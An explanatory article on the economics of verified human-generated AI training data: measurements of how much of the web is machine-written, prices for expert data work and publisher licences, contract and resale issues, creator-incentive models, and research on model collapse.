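# Markets for verified human-generated data

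## Human-generated data and the spread of machine text

Human-generated data is text, judgments or test items whose content came from a person rather than a language model. AI companies train and test their systems on such data. Before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, they could largely assume that data had a human origin, because machines produced little fluent prose, but they no longer can. In a market for verified human-generated data, buyers would pay extra for proof that a person did the work. This would require that human origin be worth something to buyers beyond the quality of the data, and that proving it cost less than it is worth to them.

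### What developers buy

A language model learns in stages. In pretraining it learns to predict very large amounts of text, much of it from the public web. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, using smaller collections of example answers, judgments and tasks. Evaluation means testing the model, ideally on questions it has never met. Human work goes into all of this, and five kinds of it are at issue:

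- archived text, such as books, newspapers, forum threads and old web pages;
- newly licensed text, meaning the current output of publishers and online platforms;
- commissioned expert work, for example a chemist's worked solution or a lawyer's memo, written to order;
- preference judgments, which record which of two or more model answers a person preferred;
- test items: questions, reference answers and grading rules for evaluation.

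Developers use archived and newly licensed text mostly for pretraining, and expert work and preference judgments for post-training. Test items have to stay out of training altogether, or a good score may only mean that the model has seen the answers.

### Human, assisted, synthetic

Synthetic data is data whose content a model produced, including a model's rewrite of something a person wrote. AI-assisted text is text a person wrote with a model's help, which can range from a spelling correction to a whole draft. Most of the hard cases fall into this category.

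If a person writes an essay in Portuguese and a model translates it into English, the original is human-generated, but the translation counts as synthetic because the model chose every English word. The translation keeps the writer's argument, examples and their order, so a buyer who wants the argument loses little by using it, but someone buying text to teach a model how people write English should not pay for it as human English.

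A writer might instead draft the essay in English and have a model correct it. If the model fixes only spelling and grammar, the text is AI-assisted, but its content is still the writer's, and most buyers would presumably accept it as human-generated. If the writer asks for smoother prose, the model may replace whole sentences, and the result is then closer to the translated essay. The definitions don't set a percentage at which correction becomes rewriting, so anyone who certifies text as human-generated will have to choose one.

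If a model writes a draft and a person edits it lightly, the text is still synthetic. If the editor cuts sections, checks the claims and writes new passages, the text becomes heavily AI-assisted, and a seller who called it human-generated would still mislead the buyer. An edited machine draft and a corrected human draft can read alike, so they can be told apart only by their provenance (the record of who or what produced the text, when and how).

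The same applies to data other than prose. A rater who pastes two answers into a chatbot and copies its verdict is selling a machine-generated judgment, even though a person submitted it.

### Why human origin is hard to buy

Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. In 1970 Phillip Nelson separated search goods, which a buyer can judge before paying, from experience goods, which a buyer can judge only by using them. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of the first and wine as an example of the second. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot check even after using them. The usual example is car repair, where the owner can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part on the bill, or whether the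 mechanic fitted one. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes how customers may still worry after paying that they bought an unnecessary treatment or paid for a service that nobody provided. A data buyer usually knows what it needs, so buying something unnecessary is a smaller risk than paying for human work that no human did.

According to *The Economics of Consumer Information Acquisition*, a 1980 survey, labels such as "search" and "experience" work better for attributes than for whole goods. This suits datasets, which have attributes of both kinds. A buyer can inspect search attributes, such as language, length and subject, in a sample. The main experience attribute is whether a model improves after training on the data. Human origin fits neither category. A developer mixes each purchase with many others, so it can rarely trace a change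 in the model to one seller. Even when it can, it learns whether the data was useful, which doesn't establish whether a person produced it, because models can produce useful data and people can produce poor data. Buyers of organic vegetables similarly pay for a fact about production that is hard to detect in the product.

Buyers can partly verify human origin, so it is not a pure credence attribute. Detection software catches some machine text, but it misses some and wrongly flags some human writing. A reliable date is better evidence, because a person almost certainly wrote a page if a trustworthy archive holds a copy from 2019. The date does not help with new text, and the seller may be as uncertain as the buyer. For example, a magazine that licenses its columns may not know which freelancers used a chatbot.

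### How much of the web is machine-written

A buyer without a certificate of human authorship has to estimate the chance that a page is machine-written from the machine-written share of the web. If models write 2% of new pages, the buyer can ignore the problem for most purposes, but if they write half, a new page picked at random is as likely to be machine-written as not. Developers also worry about model collapse, the loss of variety and accuracy in models that train repeatedly on earlier models' output, and this risk depends on the same share.

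A 2022 report from the police agency Europol estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, according to Axios's *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). Early measurements were lower. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024) used detectors set to wrongly flag only 1% of articles from before GPT-3.5, the generation of models behind the first ChatGPT. The detectors flagged over 5% of newly created English Wikipedia articles, a figure the researchers treat as a lower bound.

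Four larger measurements have followed, with headline figures from 10% to 50%. Much of the spread comes from whether each team counted everything on the web at a given moment, including old pages (the stock), or only what people and companies published in a given month or quarter (the flow).

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most recent and most elaborate estimate of the stock of machine text on the web. The team took 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots by Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly archives the public web, covering January 2019 to August 2026. They sorted websites into six tiers by PageRank, a measure of how many well-linked sites link to a site, and took every site in the top tier and a random sample from the others. They then ran two detectors on the text. Models wrote very little of the web before 2022, so the team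 estimated the false-positive rate from how often the detectors flagged earlier pages. They estimated the rate of misses from texts labelled as machine-written. After correcting for both kinds of error and reweighting the sample to match the whole crawl, they estimated that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. That share had grown by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year since then.

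The share varied widely around that average. It was 11.6% on the most central sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and 27.5% on the least central, which include small businesses, local organisations and personal pages. It was 32.8% on pages only in English and 17.0% on pages with no English, although the detectors are much weaker outside English. It was 29.5% on .com addresses, compared with about 6% on .edu and .gov.

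Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) also measured how much existing web text is machine-written, in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, for the Pew Research Center. They drew 10,000 random English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots and counted a page if a detector scored it at 0.2 or more on a scale from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully machine). In July 2026, 10% of pages met that threshold. Among pages published after ChatGPT's release, 35% did. The 35% figure is less reliable because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code, and those pages are not a random subset, according to Pew's methodology.

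*AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, published by the marketing firm Graphite in May 2026, estimates the machine-written share of newly published articles. Graphite's researchers selected 55,400 English articles and listicles from Common Crawl, each with a publication date and at least 100 words. They ran three commercial detectors, counted an article as machine-written when most of it appeared to be (one detector only classifies whole articles), and averaged the results. The machine-written share reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's launch and 48% within two, and it has stayed near 50% since early 2025. The researchers suspect that publishers held back because such articles do poorly in search results. They did not test how well the detectors handle machine drafts that a person has edited, so the plateau could partly reflect people editing more of those drafts.

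In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled addresses that the Internet Archive first captured between August 2022 and May 2025. They took at most one page per site and ran an AI-text detector on the longest paragraph of each English page. By mid-2025, the detector classed roughly 35% of new websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

| Measurement | What it covers | What counts as machine text | Share |
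|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Stock of pages, all languages, at least 500 characters | AI-generated or AI-edited, corrected for detector errors | About 24%, August 2026 |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Stock of English pages | Detector score of 0.2 or more | 10%, July 2026 |
| Bestvater and colleagues, dated pages | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | Detector score of 0.2 or more | 35%, July 2026 |
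| Graphite | Flow of English articles, at least 100 words | Mostly AI-generated or AI-assisted | About 50%, early 2026 |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Flow of English websites, one page each | Longest paragraph AI-generated or AI-assisted | About 35%, mid-2025 |

### Why the figures differ

The machine-written share of all web pages lags behind the machine-written share of new pages. If *S* is the first share, *F* is the second, and *r* is the fraction of all pages that new ones replace each year, then *S* changes by roughly *r*(*F* − *S*) a year. For example, if new pages replace a fifth of all pages each year and models write half of the new ones, an overall share of 10% rises by 8 points in the following year, and a share of 24% by about 5. Graphite's flat line is therefore compatible with a continuing rise in the machine-written share of the whole web.

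A constant flow fits less easily with the acceleration that Visokay and colleagues found after January 2025, because the stock should grow more slowly as it catches up. The acceleration is partly due to models writing few new pages in early 2023, which lowers the average for the earlier period. The rest may come from pages that are not articles. The two least central tiers account for nearly four-fifths of the increase since the end of 2021, and typical sites there belong to businesses such as dog-walking services and roofing contractors. Graphite's sample excludes pages that only advertise such services. Owners can also have a model rewrite an old page, which raises the stock without adding to the flow.

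Graphite also samples articles, whereas Dolezal and colleagues count each website once. A content farm with ten thousand articles therefore counts ten thousand times as much in Graphite's sampling as a site with one, which alone could put Graphite's figure above theirs. Their 35% matches Pew's 35% partly by luck, because Pew's number averages over everything dated since November 2022, including months when few people used chatbots to write.

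The gap between the two stock estimates is harder to explain. Both teams used Common Crawl and the same open detector, a month apart, yet Pew's estimate for English pages is 10% and Visokay and colleagues' is 32.8%. Missed machine text explains part of the gap. If *p* is the true share, *s* the detector's sensitivity (the share of machine text it catches) and *f* its false-positive rate, the detector flags a share *q* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*, so *p* = (*q* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*). With Pew's 10%, its false-positive rate of around 1%, and the 72.5% sensitivity that Visokay and colleagues measured on fully machine-written English, *p* is about 13%. For the true share to be 32.8%, the detector would have had to miss about seven in ten machine-written pages in Pew's sample.

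The teams also fed the detector different text. Visokay and colleagues stripped out menus and other boilerplate and dropped pages with under 500 characters, while Pew used the body text of the page as Common Crawl stores it, where leftover clutter may make machine text harder to detect. Their settings also differed. For Visokay and colleagues, the detector wrongly flagged 4.5% of English pages from before 2022. Neither team's choices are plainly wrong. When the Pew Research Center reran 62,370 pages through a stronger commercial detector, it got similar totals, so its low figure is not specific to one detector. For English pages, 10% is best read as a minimum and a third as a plausible upper estimate.

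Text that people write with a model's help is also hard to classify. Visokay and colleagues tested their two detectors on 258 texts that people had written with current models. In the median text, the models supplied 77% of the words and word fragments. One detector flagged 94% of the texts and the other 34%.

For a buyer of newly licensed text, the kind of source matters more than any web-wide average. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 articles from 1,500 American newspapers in the summer of 2025, which found detectable AI use in roughly 9%, mostly at small local outlets. Commissioned work, preference judgments and test items do not come from the open web, and none of these surveys covers them. Dolezal and colleagues expect post-training to avoid the problem largely because it uses mostly newly made data. That is a fair point about contamination from web pages, but contractors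 could still use chatbots to produce the new data.

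## What human data sells for today

Developers get human data mainly by paying people to produce it or by licensing existing text. Most of the money goes to newly produced data. Surge AI, Scale AI and Mercor, three large suppliers of it, together took in somewhat under $3 billion in 2025, while the news and forum licences with public annual prices total less than $250 million a year. Both kinds of seller offer human origin as part of the product, but neither charges for it separately.

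### Commissioned work

Mercor recruits lawyers, doctors, programmers and other professionals to write training material and grade models' answers. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, 70% more than a year earlier and more than in all of 2025. The news site The Information reported these figures from a financial document, and *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) summarised its report in Chinese. About 91% of the revenue came from AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Mercor's gross margin was 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. It pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, which would be about $410 million for the half-year. The remaining third has to cover recruitment, quality control and profit, so an expensive method of verifying human work would either raise Mercor's prices or use up much of that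 third.

In November 2026 Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double its October 2025 valuation (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*). To depend less on AI labs, Mercor plans to sell tests and training to ordinary companies, according to its chief executive (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). It expects model developers to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030. It also plans to open an Asian office next year, partly to serve Chinese developers (Osawa, *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*).

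Surge AI was the largest of the three in 2025, with revenue of $1.4 billion (Moreau, 2026, *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI*), up from $1.2 billion in 2024 (Nguyen, 2025, *Meet Edwin Chen, MIT graduate and youngest billionaire*). In September 2025 its founder said it had more than a million contractors. Scale AI's revenue rose from $870 million in 2024 to just under $1 billion in 2025 (Forbes, 2026, *Inside Scale AI’s Business After Meta’s Bombshell $14 Billion Deal*). Scale's total is less comparable because the company has moved towards helping businesses and government agencies build their own AI applications.

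Some newer suppliers sell finished data rather than people's time. Snorkel AI's annualised revenue grew from about $20 million to more than $350 million in a year (中财网, *AI训练数据需求井喷 Snorkel AI估值3倍飙升至35亿美元*, 2026), and investors valued it at $3.5 billion in September (Deutscher, *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*, 2026). Snorkel's experts design scenarios and scoring rules, and AI models do much of the quality checking. The Paris startup OOAK sells labs real company records for training agents, and its annualised revenue has passed $100 million (Dina, *Paris startup OOAK passes a $100m revenue run rate*, 2026). Neither product is necessarily all human work. Recent company records presumably contain emails and reports that chatbots drafted, and a developer training an agent for office work may want them anyway.

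Pay for individual workers varies widely. Recruiters advertise up to $400 an hour for lawyers, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. At Mercor's average split, a lab would pay about $600 an hour for a $400 lawyer. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 American data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, found a median wage of $15 an hour and a median of 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds of the workers spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for that time. Three unpaid hours on top of 29 paid ones would reduce a $15 wage to about $13.60 an hour.

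### Licensed text

Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026) is the most complete public list of news and forum deals. A public relations firm compiles it, mostly from press reports the parties have not confirmed, and it gives a price for only about one deal in five. The largest of these is News Corp's agreement with OpenAI, reportedly worth $250 million or more over five years. In March 2026 Meta agreed to pay News Corp up to $50 million a year for at least three years. Mediaweek's *Meta to pay News Corp up to US$50m a year* (2026) reports that the licence includes the archives and lets Meta train on the articles and retrieve them to answer users' questions.

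Google pays Reddit about $60 million a year. When Reddit went public, it disclosed data contracts worth $203 million in total, with terms of two to three years, according to Quartz (2026). Amazon reportedly pays the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year, and OpenAI pays the Financial Times $5 million to $10 million. Prices outside the large Western publishers are lower. In September 2026, OpenAI reportedly agreed to pay about $5 million a year to the publisher of the Times of India and about $3 million to the Indian Express Group. In November, OpenAI signed two French groups, LVMH's media division and Groupe Figaro, on undisclosed terms. Anthropic reportedly signed the Associated Press that month for live election results.

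Payment is moving from flat fees towards charges for use. Digiday reported that the head of the magazine publisher People Inc. called Microsoft's marketplace "a la carte" and the publisher's earlier deal with OpenAI "all you can eat". Amazon pays the British publisher Reach according to use, and the answer engine ProRata shares half its revenue with publishers. Pay-per-crawl schemes charge earlier, when an AI company's software fetches a page. In all of these schemes, the fee depends on how often a page is fetched or used, regardless of whether a journalist or a chatbot wrote it.

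### The price of a million words

Books are the only licensed text whose price per word is easy to estimate, because publishers don't release word counts with their deals. An unnamed technology company offered $2,500 per chosen book for up to three years of training use, according to Fortune's *HarperCollins strikes AI training deal with unnamed company* (2024). *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) gives the price as $5,000 a title, split equally between author and publisher, so the $2,500 is presumably one party's half.

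The other price for books comes from a lawsuit that authors brought against Anthropic for downloading their books from pirate libraries. In July 2026 a judge approved a settlement of $1.5 billion for 482,460 works, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). That is $3,109 a work before legal fees and costs.

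The table converts these sums to prices per million words, assuming a book has 80,000 words. It also includes two kinds of paid work for comparison, assuming a person produces 500 finished words an hour.

| Payment | Reported price | Per million words |
|---|---|---|
| HarperCollins licence, up to three years | $5,000 a title | About $62,500 |
| Anthropic settlement | $3,109 a work | About $39,000 |
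| Lawyer writing to order | $400 an hour | About $800,000 |
| Median American data worker | $15 an hour | About $30,000 |

The wage figures leave out the supplier's share, and a careful lawyer may write far fewer than 500 words an hour. Even without adjusting for either, new expert text costs more than ten times as much per word as a licensed book. A language model can produce a million words for a tiny fraction of any of these sums, but the buyer may not want them.

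### What the prices pay for

The gap between $15 and $400 an hour reflects the scarcity of some skills and what people who have them, such as lawyers, could earn elsewhere. Human origin doesn't explain the gap, because people do the work at both rates.

The Anthropic settlement pays for a legal wrong. JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) reports that the judge then in charge of the case had already held that AI companies may train on books they have bought legally, so the authors' remaining claim concerned piracy. The settlement covers only books whose owners had registered them with the US Copyright Office within certain time limits. Human authorship was not enough to qualify, since authors with unregistered books, presumably also written by people, objected and got nothing. The settlement is also not a licence. Authors gave up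 claims about Anthropic's past copying but kept any claims about its models' output and about its conduct from 25 August 2025 onwards.

Legal safety also explains much of the HarperCollins price. Under that ruling a developer could buy one copy of a novel, scan it and train on it, but it might still pay $5,000 because the law is unsettled. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar case in which another court accepted Meta's use of pirated books but stressed that a better factual record could have changed the result. News publishers use the same uncertainty in bargaining. News Corp, the New York Times, CNN and Reddit each license text to some AI companies while suing others, and the Brazilian newspaper Folha de S.Paulo dropped its suit against OpenAI as part of a commercial deal.

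Other buyers pay for fresh data. A chatbot that answers questions about today's election needs today's results, which no archive can supply. The buyer wants the results to be accurate and early, and it hardly matters whether a person typed them.

Exclusivity can also raise the price, though most licences are non-exclusive. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe News Corp's deal with OpenAI as an exception that earned a premium for exclusivity. News Corp has since sold to Meta for up to $50 million a year, about what OpenAI pays, so any exclusivity must have been limited in scope or time.

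A direct measure of the human premium would compare two offers of the same material, alike in subject, skill, quality and legal rights, where only one comes with proof of human authorship. None of these transactions allows that comparison. Google's deal with Reddit may come closest, since most of Reddit's writers are unpaid amateurs and expertise explains less of the price. But Google also bought permission and a live feed, and much of the archive dates from before chatbots, when nobody needed proof. In expert work, human origin is a condition of the sale. A lab that pays $400 for an hour of a lawyer's time expects the lawyer's own judgment, and it would pay almost nothing for an answer it could have got from a chatbot. The difference between those two prices includes payment for the lawyer's skill, so it overstates the premium for human origin alone.

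### What contracts promise about AI use

Developers also have a legal reason to keep machine text out of the data they buy. OpenAI, Anthropic and others restrict customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models. If a contractor on a Google project has Anthropic's model Claude write the answers, the contractor has probably broken Anthropic's terms, and Google unknowingly trains on a rival's output. Anthropic might find it hard to recover anything from Google, since a contract normally binds only its parties, but Google would have a dataset that it could not easily defend in a dispute.

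This concern is narrower than a demand for human work. A developer can train on its own model's output without breaking a competitor's terms, and the licences of some downloadable models allow training on their output. A supplier could therefore satisfy the lawyers by promising that no restricted model produced the data, even if a permitted model generated all of it.

Most data contracts are private, so it is hard to say how strong the usual promises are. Suppliers of expert work commonly forbid contractors to have a chatbot do the task, and some have dismissed people for it. A ban on all AI use would be impractical because suppliers use AI themselves. Snorkel uses models to check its experts' work, and Foody writes that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on employee salaries. A workable promise has to name the steps that people must do. For example, it could require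 a chemist to devise the problem and solve it alone, but allow software to check the formatting and look for duplicates.

Payment terms about quality are easier to enforce than terms about whether a human did the work. Dai and colleagues observe that AI platforms routinely base contracts on things they can check, such as automated tests for code, scores against a grading rubric, and experts' credentials. These checks can show that a contractor is a lawyer and that a memo is good, but not that the lawyer wrote the memo without using a model.

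News licences seem to provide even less assurance. Everything-PR's tracker lists fees, durations and the titles covered, but doesn't mention a guarantee of human authorship for any deal. Many publishers would have trouble giving one, given the audit that found detectable AI use in roughly 9% of American newspaper articles. A guarantee would add little for archives from before 2022, because the publication date already suggests that people wrote the articles.

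### Why developers supervise suppliers themselves

The labs work closely with a few suppliers of human data, although in principle they could buy certified data on an open exchange. One reason is that they order data to fit a particular model. If a model makes mistakes in tax law, its developer wants problems on which it fails, with solutions in a certain format, and will probably revise the instructions after seeing the first batch. A dataset produced earlier for a general market is a poor substitute, even if humans wrote all of it.

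Secrecy is another reason. A list of tasks reveals what a lab is trying to improve and where its model is weak, and an open exchange would show that list to more people. When Meta bought 49% of Scale for $14 billion in 2025, Forbes reported that many in the industry doubted a rival lab would still trust Scale with its data. Meta suspended work with Mercor after a supply-chain attack in March 2026 and had not resumed it by July.

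Close supervision also lets the buyer punish bad work. A supplier that earns 91% of its revenue from model developers depends on keeping the large ones. Its customers can demand records, change the rules for contractors, or move the next project elsewhere. They can do so without proving in court that a particular answer came from a chatbot, which they might have to do after a one-time purchase from a stranger. The arrangement works less well for a small buyer, which has no large future orders to withhold and would gain more from a certificate it could trust.

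### Copying and resale

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe a "verification paradox" in the sale of data. A buyer can't judge a dataset without examining it, but examining it makes it possible to keep a copy. Someone who reads a file of solved chemistry problems, for example, may already have what the seller hoped to charge for. Sellers can limit the loss by showing only a small sample, but the buyer then has to guess about the rest.

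Inspection also can't settle who has the right to sell the data, and even an investigation may leave that uncertain. The same dataset is worth different amounts to different buyers. A thousand solved organic chemistry problems may be valuable to a developer whose model is weak in the subject and nearly worthless to one that already has a million. Together these problems keep most sales private and individually negotiated. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point out that grain markets, too, had chronic quality disputes before official grading. But an inspector can grade wheat from a sample, whereas the human origin of a text depends on how it was made, which a sample may not show.

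Copying also affects who pays for verification. If a dataset costs *c* to produce and *v* to verify, and the seller licenses it to *n* buyers, each must pay (*c* + *v*)/*n* on average for the seller to break even. If production costs $900,000 and verification $100,000, a sole buyer must pay $1 million, but ten buyers need pay only $100,000 each, including $10,000 for verification. Certification is therefore easier to fund for newspapers, books and forums, whose owners can sell the same text many times, than for commissioned work, which usually has one buyer who must bear the whole cost. However, selling a set of test questions to more buyers can destroy its value, because each additional buyer raises the risk that the questions leak into training data.

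Resale limits what a seller can earn. The first buyer could pass on perfect copies at almost no cost, so a seller has to restrict resale by contract and detect breaches. The people who wrote the text often get none of the revenue. Only seven of the 24 major deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined paid the original creators. Le Monde's journalists get a 25% share, which they won through their union, but Reddit's users get nothing from the $60 million Google pays Reddit.

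### How licensing rules affect effort and originality

If creators earn little from AI companies, they may produce less new text for those companies to train on. Dai and colleagues study this with a mathematical model of one AI firm and many creators. They let *X* stand for the best answer to a user's question, and treat creator *i*'s text as an imperfect signal of it:

*s*ᵢ = *X* + *ε*ᵢ + *β*ᵢ*η*

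The term *ε*ᵢ is creator *i*'s own error. Its variance is 1/*h*ᵢ, where *h*ᵢ is effort, so more effort makes the text more precise. *η* is an error or fashion that all creators share, and *β*ᵢ measures how far creator *i* follows it. An original creator has a *β* near zero.

The firm offers each creator a price *p*ᵢ per unit of effort. Effort *h*ᵢ costs the creator *ch*ᵢ²/2, so the most profitable choice is *h*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ/*c*. The firm combines all the texts into one estimate of *X* and earns revenue equal to *K*, the precision of that estimate (one divided by its variance). If the law lets the firm take text for free, price and effort are both zero. This prediction is too strong because creators in the model have no other income, whereas real writers also have readers, employers and reputations. The weaker claim that free use reduces effort is more plausible when chatbots also draw those readers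 away. Dai and colleagues cite the fall in traffic to Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions.

Strong property rights don't solve the problem in the model, because a single buyer uses its market power to pay too little. For an original creator, each unit of effort adds one unit to *K*. The firm pays *p* × *h* = *ch*², so it maximises *h* − *ch*² and chooses *h* = 1/(2*c*). The cost to society is only the effort, *ch*²/2, because the rest of the payment is a transfer. The best choice for society is therefore *h* = 1/*c*, twice as much. The firm buys less because it would have to pay a higher price for every unit of effort, including units that the creator would have supplied for less.

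The shortfall is smaller for conventional creators. In a large crowd of *N* creators who all share the same error, extra effort adds little because it can't remove that error. The marginal value of one creator's effort *h* is approximately 1/(*aNh*)², where *a* is *β*² times the variance of *η*. The firm sets this equal to 2*ch*, which gives *h*³ = 1/(2*ca*²*N*²). A planner acting for society would set it equal to *ch*, which gives *h*³ = 1/(*ca*²*N*²). Effort under the firm is therefore the cube root of one half, or about 0.79, of the planner's level, compared with 0.5 for the original creator.

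The market supplies only half the original work that would be worth producing, but nearly four-fifths of the conventional work. Dai and colleagues call this difference the "originality penalty". The term doesn't mean that original work earns less. In the example just given, the crowd's price per unit of effort falls towards zero as the crowd grows, while the original creator's price stays the same.

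OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft all buy text, so the assumption of a single buyer is an exaggeration, but it partly reflects the balance of power between buyers and publishers. A publishing executive told the Reuters Institute that publishers are fragmented while the other side is "a handful of players with endless resources".

In a second version of the model, creators use AI tools as they write. As the tools improve, creators rely on them more, and their texts share more of the same errors. The next round of training uses those texts, which makes the AI model worse. Dai and colleagues call this the "curse of precision". It differs from ordinary model collapse because the firm keeps buying new text from people. A certificate that accepted heavily AI-assisted text as human would not prevent this decline.

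Dai and colleagues propose an intermediary that bargains for all creators together, as music rights societies do. The AI firm pays the intermediary a lump sum plus an amount that rises with effort, and the intermediary divides the money according to how much each creator adds to the total value. With full information, this restores effort to the level that would be best for society. But the intermediary would have to know each creator's effort, which Dai and colleagues assume it can infer from measures of quality such as tests and rubric scores. If a chatbot can achieve the same scores, a creator can use one to collect the payment without making the effort, so the intermediary also has to find out whether the creator did the work.

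## What human origin is worth to a model builder

The most a developer should pay for human data is the value it adds over the best alternative, plus the cost of that alternative. Suppose a human dataset would make a model $100,000 more valuable to its developer, and a $1,000 synthetic dataset would make it $90,000 more valuable. The developer should then pay at most $11,000 for the human dataset, which is $10,000 for the extra improvement plus the $1,000 saved by not buying the synthetic data. If the synthetic data were just as good, the limit would fall to $1,000, however much the human data had cost to produce.

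### How model collapse works

The best-known argument for paying more for human text is the risk of model collapse, in which models get worse as they train on earlier models' output. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) divides this decline into two stages. In early collapse, the models lose information about rare cases. In late collapse, their output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data.

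Shumailov and colleagues trace the decline to errors that build up from one generation to the next. A finite sample misses some rare cases by chance, and this error alone is enough to cause collapse. A model may also be too simple to represent the data, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks. Finally, training may fail to find the best fit even when the model could represent it.

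For example, suppose a collection of 1,000 documents has one document on each of 100 rare topics, and the rest cover a few common topics. A perfect model learns these proportions exactly, then writes 1,000 new documents, choosing each topic at random in those proportions. The chance that it skips any given rare topic is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so around 37 of the 100 disappear in the first generation. If the next model trains only on the new documents, it can't bring those topics back, and it loses more in the same way. On average, 53 topics are gone after two generations, 73 after five and 84 after ten. After ten generations, the 16 survivors have about six documents each. A topic that began with half of all documents would typically have drifted by only about 5 percentage points, so a developer who checked only common topics would notice little.

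Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate a replacement for the whole training set, trained the next model on the replacement, and repeated the process. Later generations got worse at predicting real articles and began to generate text that the first model would almost never have produced. When each generation was also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, the damage was minor.

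### Keeping the old text

Developers do not normally throw away their old data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacing old data with adding to it. They trained series of language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The error on held-out stories rose from one generation to the next when each model's output replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when they added the output to that data.

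When models train on earlier models' output, keeping the old data limits how much error builds up. Suppose each "model" is only an estimate of an average, and one batch of human data gives an estimate with a squared error of 1. If each generation sees only the previous one's output, each new generation adds 1, so the squared error after *n* generations is *n*. If all output is instead added to a pool that keeps the human data, the *i*-th batch is only 1/*i* of the pool. Its error moves the estimate by 1/*i* as much, which adds 1/*i*² to the squared error. The total, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a bound of this kind for linear regression.

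A bounded error can still be a bad result for a developer who wants a better model. In the same example, ten batches of human data would reduce the squared error to 0.1, while one human batch followed by nine machine-made ones leaves it at 1.55. The machine text does limited harm, but it replaces human text the model could have learned from.

The experiment also provides little evidence about the value of human origin, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated TinyStories. The models did well because their training data still included the first generation, even though no person wrote it. Accumulation worked less well for images. Models that generated human faces still lost variety over the generations, including details such as glasses, though much more slowly than with replacement.

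### Machine text without labels

A new web crawl contains both human and machine text, usually with no labels to tell them apart. Turgeman and Tirer (2026) analysed this case mathematically in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*. They estimated the centre and spread of a bell-shaped distribution from a growing pool of samples. In each new batch, a share *α* came from the current model and the rest from the true distribution, and the estimator treated all samples alike. They proved that the estimate still converges on the truth for any fixed *α* below 1. Machine-made samples on average repeat the model's current error, but the human samples continually move the estimate back towards the true values.

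If *α* is below one half, the squared error after *t* batches shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*, as it would with human data alone. Above one half, it shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/*t* raised to the power 2(1 − *α*). To halve the squared error, a developer needs twice as much data when *α* is 0.3, four times as much when it is 0.75, and 32 times as much when it is 0.9.

Machine text also raises error when its share, *α*, is below one half. Under the same recursion, the long-run squared error is 1/(1 − 2*α*) times what an equal amount of purely human data would give. If the developer could find and delete the machine text, the factor would be 1/(1 − *α*). At 35%, the share that Dolezal and colleagues found among new websites, the factors are 3.3 and 1.5, so perfect detection would roughly halve the error. At 45%, they are 10 and 1.8. By Graphite's count, models already write about half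 of new articles, which is close to the share at which detection becomes very valuable in theory.

Developers face better conditions on the web than in this theory in some ways. Machine text on the web comes from many companies' models, and people select and correct it before publishing, so it doesn't simply repeat one model's errors. Developers also start with a very large stock of older human text.

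A developer worried only about training on its own output may not need certificates of human authorship. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) studies a game in which a learner sees examples from an unknown language and must eventually produce only new, valid sentences. An opponent may feed the learner's earlier sentences, including its mistakes, back to it as examples. If success means that a fixed number of examples is enough for every language under consideration, this feedback does no harm, because the learner can restrict its output at first and then ignore examples that match what it has produced. Under some weaker definitions of success, the feedback makes solvable problems unsolvable. In practice, a developer could recognise its own text without a data seller, using a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern) or a log of past outputs, but these methods would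 not catch text from rivals' models.

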